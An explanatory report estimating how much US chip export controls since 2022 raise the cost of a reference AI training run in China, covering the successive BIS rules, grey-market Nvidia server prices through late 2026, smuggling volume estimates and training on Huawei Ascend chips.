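# How much chip export controls add to the cost of AI training in restricted states

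## The controls since 2022 and the chips they left on sale

Export controls on AI chips require sellers to get a government licence before shipping the fastest processors to certain countries. The United States imposed these controls on China in October 2022 and in 2023 extended them to the other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. China has by far the largest AI industry of these countries, so nearly all the evidence on the controls' cost comes from there.

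Chinese developers have kept training large models under the controls. They have used weaker chips that were legal to sell, Chinese-made chips, chips rented in other countries, and banned chips from the grey market (sales inside China of chips that US rules bar from export there). Each of these options raises the cost of training. The cost premium is the cost of a training run in a restricted state divided by the cost of the same run for a buyer with free access to chips, so a premium of 1.5 means the run costs 50% more. Its size depends first on which chips the rules left on sale, which has changed about once a year.

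### What a training chip does

Training a neural network consists almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip is a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units that do this in parallel. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, rates its H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format FP16 and at twice that in the 8-bit format FP8. Newer chips also work in 4 bits (FP4). No training run reaches the rated peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The share of the peak that a run achieves is called its utilization, and 40% is typical.

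The reference run for comparing these routes is a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the size above which the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk. In FP16 at 40% utilization, a single H100 would take about 800 years to complete the run, and 10,000 would take about a month.

Developers link thousands of chips to save time and because large models don't fit in one chip's memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, while a model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 800 gigabytes in FP16, not counting the working data that training adds. Developers therefore spread both the model and its training text over many chips, which must combine their results after each step before starting the next. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which the chips exchange data. When it is low, their expensive arithmetic units sit idle.

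Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory, matters much more for running a finished model than for training one. In FP16 each parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model processes. That is one operation per byte read, per token. An H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it is fully used only if about 300 tokens share each reading of the parameters. Training easily meets this condition because the chip processes thousands of tokens of known text together. A model answering a user produces its tokens one after another and has to read its parameters again for each. Serving many users at once lets their tokens share each reading, but the chip must still read the stored context of every conversation separately. For most of the period,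 the US rules capped arithmetic and ignored memory, so they restricted training heavily but had little effect on running models.

### October 2022: two tests at once

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, issued a rule requiring a licence to export a chip to China if it met both of two thresholds. Its interconnect bandwidth had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the number format, had to be at least 4,800. BIS now calls that product total processing performance (TPP).

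Nvidia's A100, then the industry's standard AI chip, scores 312 × 16 = 4,992 and has links of exactly 600 GB/s, so the thresholds were just low enough to cover it. The newer H100, at 15,832 and 900 GB/s, was far above both. BIS reviewed licence applications under a presumption of denial, which made the requirement a ban in practice.

The rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, so Nvidia could comply by staying below one of them. It cut interconnect bandwidth to 400 GB/s, left FP16 speed unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 (from late 2022) and the H800 (from 2023). These were the first downgraded chips, meaning chips whose maker has reduced their speed or interconnect to stay under an export limit. For a year, Chinese laboratories could therefore legally buy a chip with the H100's full arithmetic speed for training but less than half its interconnect bandwidth,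 a limit that engineers can partly work around in software.

### October 2023: arithmetic alone

BIS closed that loophole on 17 October 2023 by dropping the interconnect test. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more then needed a licence, including the A800 and H800. BIS also added a limit on performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop makers from avoiding the TPP limit by selling many small, fast chips in place of one large one. Exporters had to at least notify BIS before selling chips in a lower band, which started at a TPP of 2,400 for less dense chips.

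Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and about 15% of the H100's arithmetic capacity. The new rule did not limit memory bandwidth and no longer limited interconnect bandwidth, so the H20 kept the full 900 GB/s links and got faster memory than the H100, at 4.0 terabytes per second (TB/s) against 3.35. By the calculation above, it needs only 37 operations per byte to stay busy, which makes it good for serving users but poor for training.

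Under the 2023 revision, exporters have also needed a licence since 17 November 2023 to sell advanced chips to any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country, even if the firm itself is elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement on 31 May 2026. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could not buy H100s unless the exporter had a licence, though it could still rent them from someone else.

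### 2025: the H20 barred and readmitted

The next change came in April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia by letter, rather than through a published regulation, that the H20 now needed a licence for China, as did any chip matching its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. This was the first time that the controls restricted an AI processor because of its memory speed. The licence requirement stayed in place, but on 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that licences would be granted, and in August President Trump confirmed that Washington would take 15% of the revenue.

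In 2025 Beijing also began to obstruct purchases of Nvidia chips. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told large technology firms to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip tailored to the Chinese market. Later that year Beijing reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. The aim was to secure customers for domestic chipmakers. For developers who wanted Nvidia hardware, these measures had much the same effect as an American ban, because they shrank the legal supply and pushed buyers toward more expensive or less convenient substitutes.

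### The H200 opening

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, with more and faster memory (4.8 TB/s). For training, this was the first legal offer of a chip with full arithmetic speed since the H800, and the first under the controls that also had full-speed links between chips.

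The regulation followed within weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers or divert manufacturing capacity from chips for American users. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped for use in the United States. The cap would therefore be zero for a chip sold only in China, such as the H800.

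The 25% charge comes from a separate measure, a tariff on certain advanced chips that Trump proclaimed on 14 January 2026. Tariffs apply to imports, and the BIS rule in effect requires chips made in Taiwan to enter the United States before they go to China. The rule allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, after an independent laboratory there has tested a sample. Shipments to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes how the government could collect its 25% when the chips entered the United States.

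On 14 July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first sizeable deliveries came that summer. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000.

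Beijing caused most of the shortfall. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China was admitting the chips under its own import licences, granted case by case, and that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. The two governments' conditions barely overlap. The American rule eases review only for users in China or Macau and keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned firms elsewhere, while Beijing wanted the chips off the mainland. Hong Kong satisfies both conditions, because US export law treats it as part of China and Chinese customs treats it as outside the mainland. Chinese regulators told companies that they could ship there, but Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

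Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026) reports that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. These sales are negligible for Nvidia but matter more to a laboratory, since 10,000 H200s can complete the reference run in about a month.

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and then interim chief executive, said that the company would ship no more licensed Hopper products to China, as reported in Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Hopper is the chip family that includes the H100, H200 and H20. Nvidia's revenue forecast for the following quarter assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's securities filing. The decision was Nvidia's own, as Washington had not withdrawn its permission, according to the headline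 of Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). H200s reached China lawfully in the second half of 2026, in the low tens of thousands on the public record, but by December no more were on the way.

### November 2026: renting abroad

Throughout this period, Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could install Nvidia's newest chips and rent them to a customer in Beijing. BIS had issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, before that month US controls did not bar data centres from offering this kind of remote access.

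A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now restricts this. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November. BIS filed the rule for public inspection on the 16th, and it took effect on the 19th. According to another law firm's alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The rule does not regulate the renting itself. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, counting data centres that share work over a network as one.

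Measured by TPP, the threshold equals about 760 H200s, or a little over 200 of Nvidia's much faster B300s. The reference run would take over a year on 760 H200s in FP16, and FP8 could at best halve that time. That is enough computing power to train small models or adapt existing ones, but hardly enough for a large run on a commercial schedule.

Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster add that the rule's assertions about whether some earlier arrangements of this kind were legal are contestable. The same document introduces licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except those going to American-owned buyers. It also formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the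 Trump administration had declined to enforce.

Sellers reacted within days. According to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026), thousands of B300s intended for data centres serving Chinese customers came up for resale, and Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. It is too early to tell how much rented capacity Chinese developers will lose, because that depends on the licences BIS grants.

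### The chips side by side

The table gives peak FP16 speeds in trillions of FLOP/s, and its interconnect figures add both directions together. The Ascend 910C is the Chinese company Huawei's closest chip to the H100, and its figures are approximate. It is the only one of the eight chips that a developer in mainland China could order new through open channels in December 2026.

| Chip | FP16 speed | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Status for buyers in China, December 2026 |
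|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence needed since 2022; slow enough for case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | On open sale until October 2023; licence needed since |
| H100 | 989 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | Licence needed since 2022; slow enough for case-by-case review since January 2026, but Nvidia ships none |
| H800 | 989 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | On open sale until October 2023; licence needed since |
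| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Licence needed since April 2025; Nvidia ships none |
| H200 | 989 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026; Nvidia ended shipments in November 2026 |
| B300 | about 2,250 | over 50,000 | 1,800 | 8.0 | Presumption of denial; above both limits of the January 2026 rule |
| Ascend 910C | about 750 | about 12,000 | about 780 | 3.2 | On sale in China; BIS warned in 2025 that using it may breach US rules |

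## Grey-market prices and what drives them

Developers in China can usually find banned Nvidia chips on the grey market. The extra cost is the markup dealers charge over the US price, usually quoted for an eight-chip server. In 2024 and 2025, buyers could expect to pay between roughly the US price and about double that. In November 2026, sellers in Shenzhen asked nearly six times the US price for the same server.

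### Prices up to the end of 2025

The first press reports gave prices for single cards. In June 2023, Reuters found dealers in Shenzhen asking about $20,000 for one A100, roughly twice the usual price. *China acquires Nvidia chips despite US ban* (TechCentral, 2024) carried an agency review of tender documents, which found that military bodies, state AI institutes and universities had bought banned chips in small batches over the previous year.

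By the summer of 2024, dealers were selling complete servers. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, some of which offered eight-chip servers for around $300,000, according to Semafor's *China’s underground AI chip market*. A trader showed the New York Times evidence of a $103 million shipment of more than 2,000 chips, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*. That comes to about $400,000 for eight chips.

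For a few deals, the resale value can be compared with the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling volumes by a research institute that tracks computing power, puts the manufacturer's price of the $103 million shipment at about $50 million, so the markup was roughly 100%. Another dealer's 4,800 chips sold for $230 million against a manufacturer's price of $180 million, a markup of 28%. The difference between these markups suggests that there was no single market price in these years.

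Loan records provide a partial check on what dealers told reporters. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) draws on a Chinese central-bank registry of equipment used to secure loans and leases. Between May and December 2024, one server-rental company financed up to 512 servers with a declared value of 1.42 billion yuan, or about $390,000 each. One lot of 128 servers, valued at up to $450,000 apiece, had 1,024 processors and a combined speed of 989 quadrillion FLOP/s, close to that of 1,024 H100s in FP16. The chips were not necessarily banned ones, since they could have been H800s bought while those were legal. Borrowers also have reason to declare a high value for their collateral. Still, the declared values are close to the $400,000 per server implied by the New York Times shipment.

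Renters of older chips, at least, paid no markup. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that a server with eight A100s rented for about $6 an hour in China and about $10 in the United States. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* also discussed this comparison.

Nvidia began shipping its next chip family, Blackwell, in December 2024, and the chips reached China within months. Early in 2025, distributors were asking more than $600,000 for an eight-chip server, according to ARPU's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips*. In July the Financial Times found servers with eight B200s, a Blackwell chip, priced at about $490,000, or 50% above the American price. It also reported that dealers had sold over $1 billion of banned chips in the three months after Washington stopped exports of the H20. Prices fell while sales were heavy, which suggests that dealers could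 still get more stock when buyers wanted it.

The markup on the newest hardware was even smaller at the end of that year. A server with eight B300s, the fastest Blackwell chip in such machines, cost about 4 million yuan ($570,000) in China and about $500,000 in the United States, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. In January 2026, press reports put the price of an H200 server at about $330,000, again 50% above the official price.

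### How many chips came in

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China in breach of US controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches one H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so a B200 counts as more than two. The central estimate is about a third of all AI computing power in China, and three times the computing power of the H20s China had imported legally before April 2025.

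The estimate averages two calculations. One tracks chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain. Epoch AI collected twelve cases from indictments and investigative reporting, involving about 157,000 chips in total, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases. The increase, which affects the result most, rests on a central assumption that investigators have found about a quarter of all diverted chips. Epoch AI chose that rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This calculation gives a median of 530,000.

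The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. The researchers assume 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. They put annual sales per dealer at about 200 to 12,000 chips, with a higher ceiling for the months when the H20 was unavailable. They then add roughly a fifth for chips that end users bring in without a dealer. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, but the range extends to 2.3 million because uncertainty about the number of dealers multiplies uncertainty about their sales.

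The two medians are close, but this is only modest support for the total, because several deals appear in the evidence for both calculations and both depend on judgements about activity that nobody has observed. Two companies also account for nine-tenths of the computing power in the twelve cases. One, which is at the centre of a US indictment, is a customer of the American server maker Supermicro. The other is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider that has denied wrongdoing. If most of the chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres turned out to be outside China, the estimate from the first calculation would fall considerably.

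Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the 2024 volume at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their work through 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips is only about a quarter higher than Zakaria's 378,000. The rest of the difference in H100-equivalents comes from Epoch AI's assumption that more of the 2025 chips were Blackwells, which the Financial Times had described as the most sought after and most widely available. The three estimates are related, since Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its 2024 dealer numbers and its range of sales per dealer from CNAS.

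Other evidence suggests that public cases capture only part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted diverted chips in six months of government records and concluded that its total was almost certainly too low.

Epoch AI estimates that yearly grey-market volume tripled, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, while markups stayed flat or fell. As long as supply could grow that fast, the markup mainly paid for the dealers' risk and handling. A large laboratory might still have struggled to assemble a cluster, because a typical order was 200 to 300 chips, according to traders who spoke to the New York Times. The reference run would take more than two and a half years on 300 H100s.

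### The surge of 2026

In April 2026 Reuters reported that a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in China, while the American price had risen only to $550,000. Chinese dealers told the Financial Times that the Chinese price had more than doubled in the six months to June, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026) put the Chinese price above 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and the American price at $400,000. The June price in China was therefore about twice the American price if a server cost $550,000 in America, as Reuters' sources said, and almost three times if it cost $400,000.

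The steepest part of the rise came in the autumn. *倒卖B300*, in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), reports Shenzhen quotes for immediate delivery of 5.5 to 7 million yuan in April, more than 15 million in September and at least 17 million ($2.5 million) on 10 October. By 9 November the price was $2.8 million, according to the headline of Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

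On 25 November the Washington Post reported that vendors in Shenzhen were quoting $3 million to $3.4 million for an Nvidia server, up from $2 million two months earlier. *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026) summarizes the report, including an estimate by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution that the same server sells for $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. One vendor said Russians and Iranians had been buying from him for four or five years, so the Shenzhen price also matters to developers in other restricted states. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the markup at five to six times the US price. The South China Morning Post reported a price of $3 million in early December, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026).

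The table converts yuan at the rates of the time. The American prices for the B200 and H200 follow from the reported markups.

| Date | Server | Price in China | US price | Ratio | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | about $490,000 | about $325,000 | 1.5 | Financial Times |
| Late 2025 | B300 | about $570,000 | about $500,000 | 1.1 | Reuters |
| January 2026 | H200 | about $330,000 | about $220,000 | 1.5 | Press reports |
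| April 2026 | B300 | about $1 million | about $550,000 | 1.8 | Reuters |
| June 2026 | B300 | over $1.1 million | about $550,000 | 2 or more | Financial Times |
| September 2026 | B300 | about $2 million | about $550,000 | 3.6 | Washington Post |
| 10 October 2026 | B300 | about $2.5 million | about $550,000 | 4.6 | Caijing |
| Late November 2026 | B300 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 5.8 | Washington Post |

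Prices of older chips also rose. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that servers with eight A100s, a chip from 2020, had tripled in price by June and cost up to $82,000. At $82,000, an A100 server costs about $33 per trillion FLOP/s of peak FP16 speed, compared with over $60 for a B300 server at the June price in China and about $31 for a new B300 in the United States. Chinese buyers of used A100s were therefore paying about as much per unit of peak speed as American buyers of new B300s, but each chip was slower, used roughly twice as much electricity per operation, and had no 8-bit floating-point format. Ten thousand A100s would need about three months for the reference run.

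### Why prices rose

Reuters' four industry sources said the shortage began in March 2026, when US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company that was passing them on to China. This scheme accounts for half of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases, so its end could plausibly have removed a large part of the supply at once. Prosecutors in Taiwan then indicted nine people in August over B300 servers, and on 23 November the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

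Beijing's import limits also reduced supply by keeping out most of the licensed H200s. In June, James said that a customs freeze and the smuggling crackdown had both contributed to the price rise. Uncertainty over the H200 had already pushed buyers toward the B300 in the spring, according to Reuters. In November, Nvidia decided to stop shipping H200s, which ended any hope of a large legal supply.

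Meanwhile, demand was growing quickly. The investment bank Morgan Stanley noted that three Chinese developers, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen team, had each reported token usage rising as much as six- or sevenfold between December and the following February and March. This demand comes from running models for users, which the B300 does particularly well because it has 288 gigabytes of fast memory. A laboratory that wants the chip for training therefore has to outbid companies that can earn money from it immediately.

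The last factor was the loss of overseas rental. Companies that found grey-market servers too expensive had been able to rent the same chips abroad. Nvidia had begun to restrict these rentals by early November by holding its cloud partners to a quota of 51% non-Chinese customers, as Downing reported. The US remote-access rule restricted them further later that month. The rule cannot explain most of the surge, because the price had risen from about $570,000 to $2.8 million before the rule existed. At most it accounts for the last few hundred thousand dollars, although traders who expected it may have raised their quotes earlier.

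Speculation probably also raised prices somewhat. Caijing reports that restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners turned to the B300 trade as prices climbed. One evening in August, some 40 or 50 people gathered outside a Shenzhen hotel where a seller was rumoured to be staying, and everyone the magazine's source asked was a middleman. A single server can attract many middlemen hoping for a commission, which may make it look like several servers for sale. No source separates the effect of speculation from that of the real shortage.

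### Rents inside and outside China

Renting a B300 outside China also became more expensive during most of this period, for reasons that had little to do with export controls. Liquid Compute, a New York company that tracks more than 200 data-centre operators, publishes an index of hourly rents per chip. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the index rose from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, then fell to $7.19 by 24 November. At 40% utilization in FP16, the reference run takes about 3.1 million B300-hours, so renting the chips would have cost about $14 million in November 2025 and $22 million a year later. Developers everywhere faced that increase, so it is not part of the premium.

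In spring 2026, rents inside China were no higher than those outside, even though a server cost almost twice as much to buy there. Reuters found one-year server contracts at up to 190,000 yuan a month, or about $4.65 per chip-hour if the server runs constantly. That is only slightly more than the index had shown the previous November, though one-year contracts normally come with a discount on the hourly rate. Chinese companies could still rent abroad, which limited what providers in China could charge.

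Since mid-November the two markets have moved in opposite directions. Rents for B300s inside China rose by nearly 10% in about two weeks, according to the South China Morning Post, while the Liquid Compute index fell 7% from its October level. Because of the rule, data centres in Asia that had planned to serve Tencent and other Chinese companies had spare capacity and looked for customers in the United States and Western Europe. Stan reported that the president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, also attributed the wave of B300 resales directly to the rule. The Chinese companies, meanwhile, turned to the limited stock of chips at home. The controls are meant to stop traders from shipping the surplus servers from Malaysia to Shenzhen, which would otherwise bring the two prices together.

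The fall outside China was small compared with the rise before it. Rents in late November were still 58% higher than a year earlier, and buyers waited 26 to 40 weeks for new B300 servers, so chips were scarce when the released capacity became available.

Rents also help explain the grey-market price. A $2 million server that runs constantly for four years costs about $7.10 per chip-hour before electricity, close to the rent outside China that autumn. The September price could therefore make sense for a buyer who would otherwise have rented abroad. At $3.2 million, the server costs $11.40 per chip-hour. A buyer would pay that only if they could no longer rent abroad or hoped that rents inside China would rise much higher.

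### What asking prices leave out

Nearly all the 2026 figures are quoted prices, which may not reflect completed sales. One middleman in the 财经杂志 article spent two months looking for B300s in Shenzhen and closed no deals. A seller who had a machine would sell it only if the buyer also contracted to buy eight more later. By December a Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300s were out of stock, while the quoted price was $3 million. The highest prices in the series therefore come from a market with very few sales.

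On 8 September a buyer could order a B300 server for delivery within four to eight weeks at 10.3 million yuan including tax, when the price for immediate delivery was above 15 million. The discount of almost a third most likely reflects the risk that the server never arrives, since it is far too large to compensate for a few weeks' delay. The contract set a penalty of 5% for late delivery and 30% for reselling the goods. A seller who had agreed on 7 million yuan and could now get 13 million would still be 3.9 million better off after paying the larger penalty. According to the same middleman, the servers available for immediate delivery came from broken contracts of this kind. Sellers tend to honour such contracts only when prices have not risen much, so the average buyer pays more than the contract price.

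Large buyers may pay less per chip than the vendors' quotes imply. In the two deals from Epoch AI's list, the markup was 28% on the order for 4,800 chips and 100% on the one for about 2,000, though two deals are thin evidence. But completing the reference run in a month would take about 530 B300 servers, which would cost $1.7 billion at November prices, compared with about $290 million in the United States. No one has reported a sale of that size at those prices, and an order that large would probably drive the price up further.

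Buyers face some costs on top of the purchase price. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, so owners have to arrange their own repairs or keep spare machines. If one server in ten stands idle as a spare or awaiting parts, the hardware cost of a run rises by 11%. The price of a server already in Shenzhen includes dealers' losses from seizures along the way, but a buyer who has paid a deposit on a future delivery bears part of that risk directly. Buyers also risk fraud. Caijing describes a buyer who lost more than 8 million yuan on an order of memory chips when an intermediary disappeared with the money.

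Many of the largest Chinese companies avoid these purchases. They fear US sanctions if they have Nvidia hardware on their books, according to Reuters' sources, and some rent from smaller operators inside China instead. Caijing interviewed an investor in a data centre in Guizhou province that had bought about 512 H200 machines, 64 B300s and 128 H100s before prices rose sharply and leased all of them to a large internet company. A laboratory with a lease from that period pays far less than the servers' current price would suggest.

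### The markup applied to the reference run

A markup on servers raises the cost of a run by a smaller proportion, because some of the cost lies elsewhere. Suppose that servers make up about 70% of the run's cost at American prices, and that the other 30%, for networking, buildings and electricity, costs the same in China. The premium is then

premium = 0.3 + 0.7 × (price in China ÷ US price).

For late November 2026, the midpoints of the two price ranges are $3.2 million and $550,000, a ratio of 5.8, which gives a premium of about 4.4. Using the ends of the ranges instead gives premiums from 3.8 to 5.1. By the same formula, the premium was 1.1 at the end of 2025, 1.6 in April 2026 and 2.8 in September. A buyer whose September contract for later delivery was honoured would have faced a premium of about 2.3.

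These figures assume that the unrestricted developer buys servers at the American list price, which few could do at short notice in late 2026. A B300 server rented out at $7.19 per chip-hour brings in about $500,000 a year, which covers its purchase price in little more than a year. Purchase prices so far below rental value go together with long waiting lists, and a developer in the United States who could not wait had to rent. A grey-market server used constantly for four years costs about $12.20 per chip-hour, including networking, buildings and electricity, which is about 1.7 times the $7.19 rental price in November 2026.

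## Training on Chinese-made chips

For a developer in China who can't or won't pay grey-market prices, the main alternative on open sale is Huawei's Ascend 910C. Training on it costs more than training on Nvidia hardware because the chips deliver less speed per dollar, use more electricity per unit of speed, and lose more time to software problems and breakdowns, and because engineers have to rewrite code they developed for Nvidia's chips. Compared with H200s, price and power add only about 20% to the cost of the reference run, but wasted chip time can multiply the cost several times over.

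### Price and power

Just before Trump approved H200 sales, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compared the H200 with the 910C in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). According to the paper, the H200 is about 32% faster and delivers about 16% more processing per dollar, which implies that it costs about 14% more than the 910C.

An earlier IFP report projected a lead of 2.9 times over the 910C for the B30A, a smaller Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed for China and Trump refused to release. That figure can be consistent with the H200's lead of 1.16 times, because the B30A is better value than the H200 and IFP measured it differently. IFP expected the B30A to match the B300's performance per dollar, and the H200 achieves only about 70% of that in 8-bit arithmetic, so the B30A's lead over the 910C in the same format is 1.16 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.7. But the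 earlier report measured speed in TPP, which takes Blackwell chips' 4-bit mode into account. A B300 performs three times as many operations in FP4 as in FP8, at half the bit length, so its TPP is 1.5 times higher when calculated from FP4. That raises the lead to about 2.5, and different price assumptions could account for the rest of the gap. The 1.7 figure is more relevant to training, because IFP found no developer using FP4 in late 2025 in a way that gained the extra speed.

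The 910C uses more electricity per operation than competing Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked 910Cs, draws about 560 kilowatts and performs 300 quadrillion FLOP/s in FP16. That is 1.9 kilowatts per quadrillion FLOP/s, compared with 1.3 for an H200 server and 0.8 for a B300 server by IFP's figures. Energy makes up about a tenth of a large cluster's cost, so the difference from the H200 adds less than 5% to the cost of a training run.

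### What actual runs reveal about utilization

On paper, the 910C has 76% of an H100's speed. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, found it reaches about 60% of an H100's speed in practice. If the H100 runs at 40% utilization, the 910C's utilization would be about 32%. Press reports in early 2025 described the finding as a result for running models, so it is only an indirect guide to training, in which thousands of chips have to stay synchronized.

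The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train the successor to its R1 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with encouragement from the authorities. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the model. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable hardware, slow links between chips and inferior software. No one has published how many chip-hours DeepSeek lost.

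As of mid-June 2026, no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips, according to *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026). Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training. Two weeks later Meituan, a food-delivery and internet company, released LongCat-2.0, which it had trained entirely on about 50,000 domestic chips. Meituan has not named the chips, but *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that they were Ascends.

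Training LongCat-2.0 took almost exactly as much compute as the reference run. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, according to the company's documentation, *LongCat-2.0*. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections, so the total is about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

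Once it was running steadily, the cluster processed just over a trillion tokens a day (杨, 2026, *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*). At that rate, the run took about 35 days and 42 million chip-hours. The same run would need 7 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilization.

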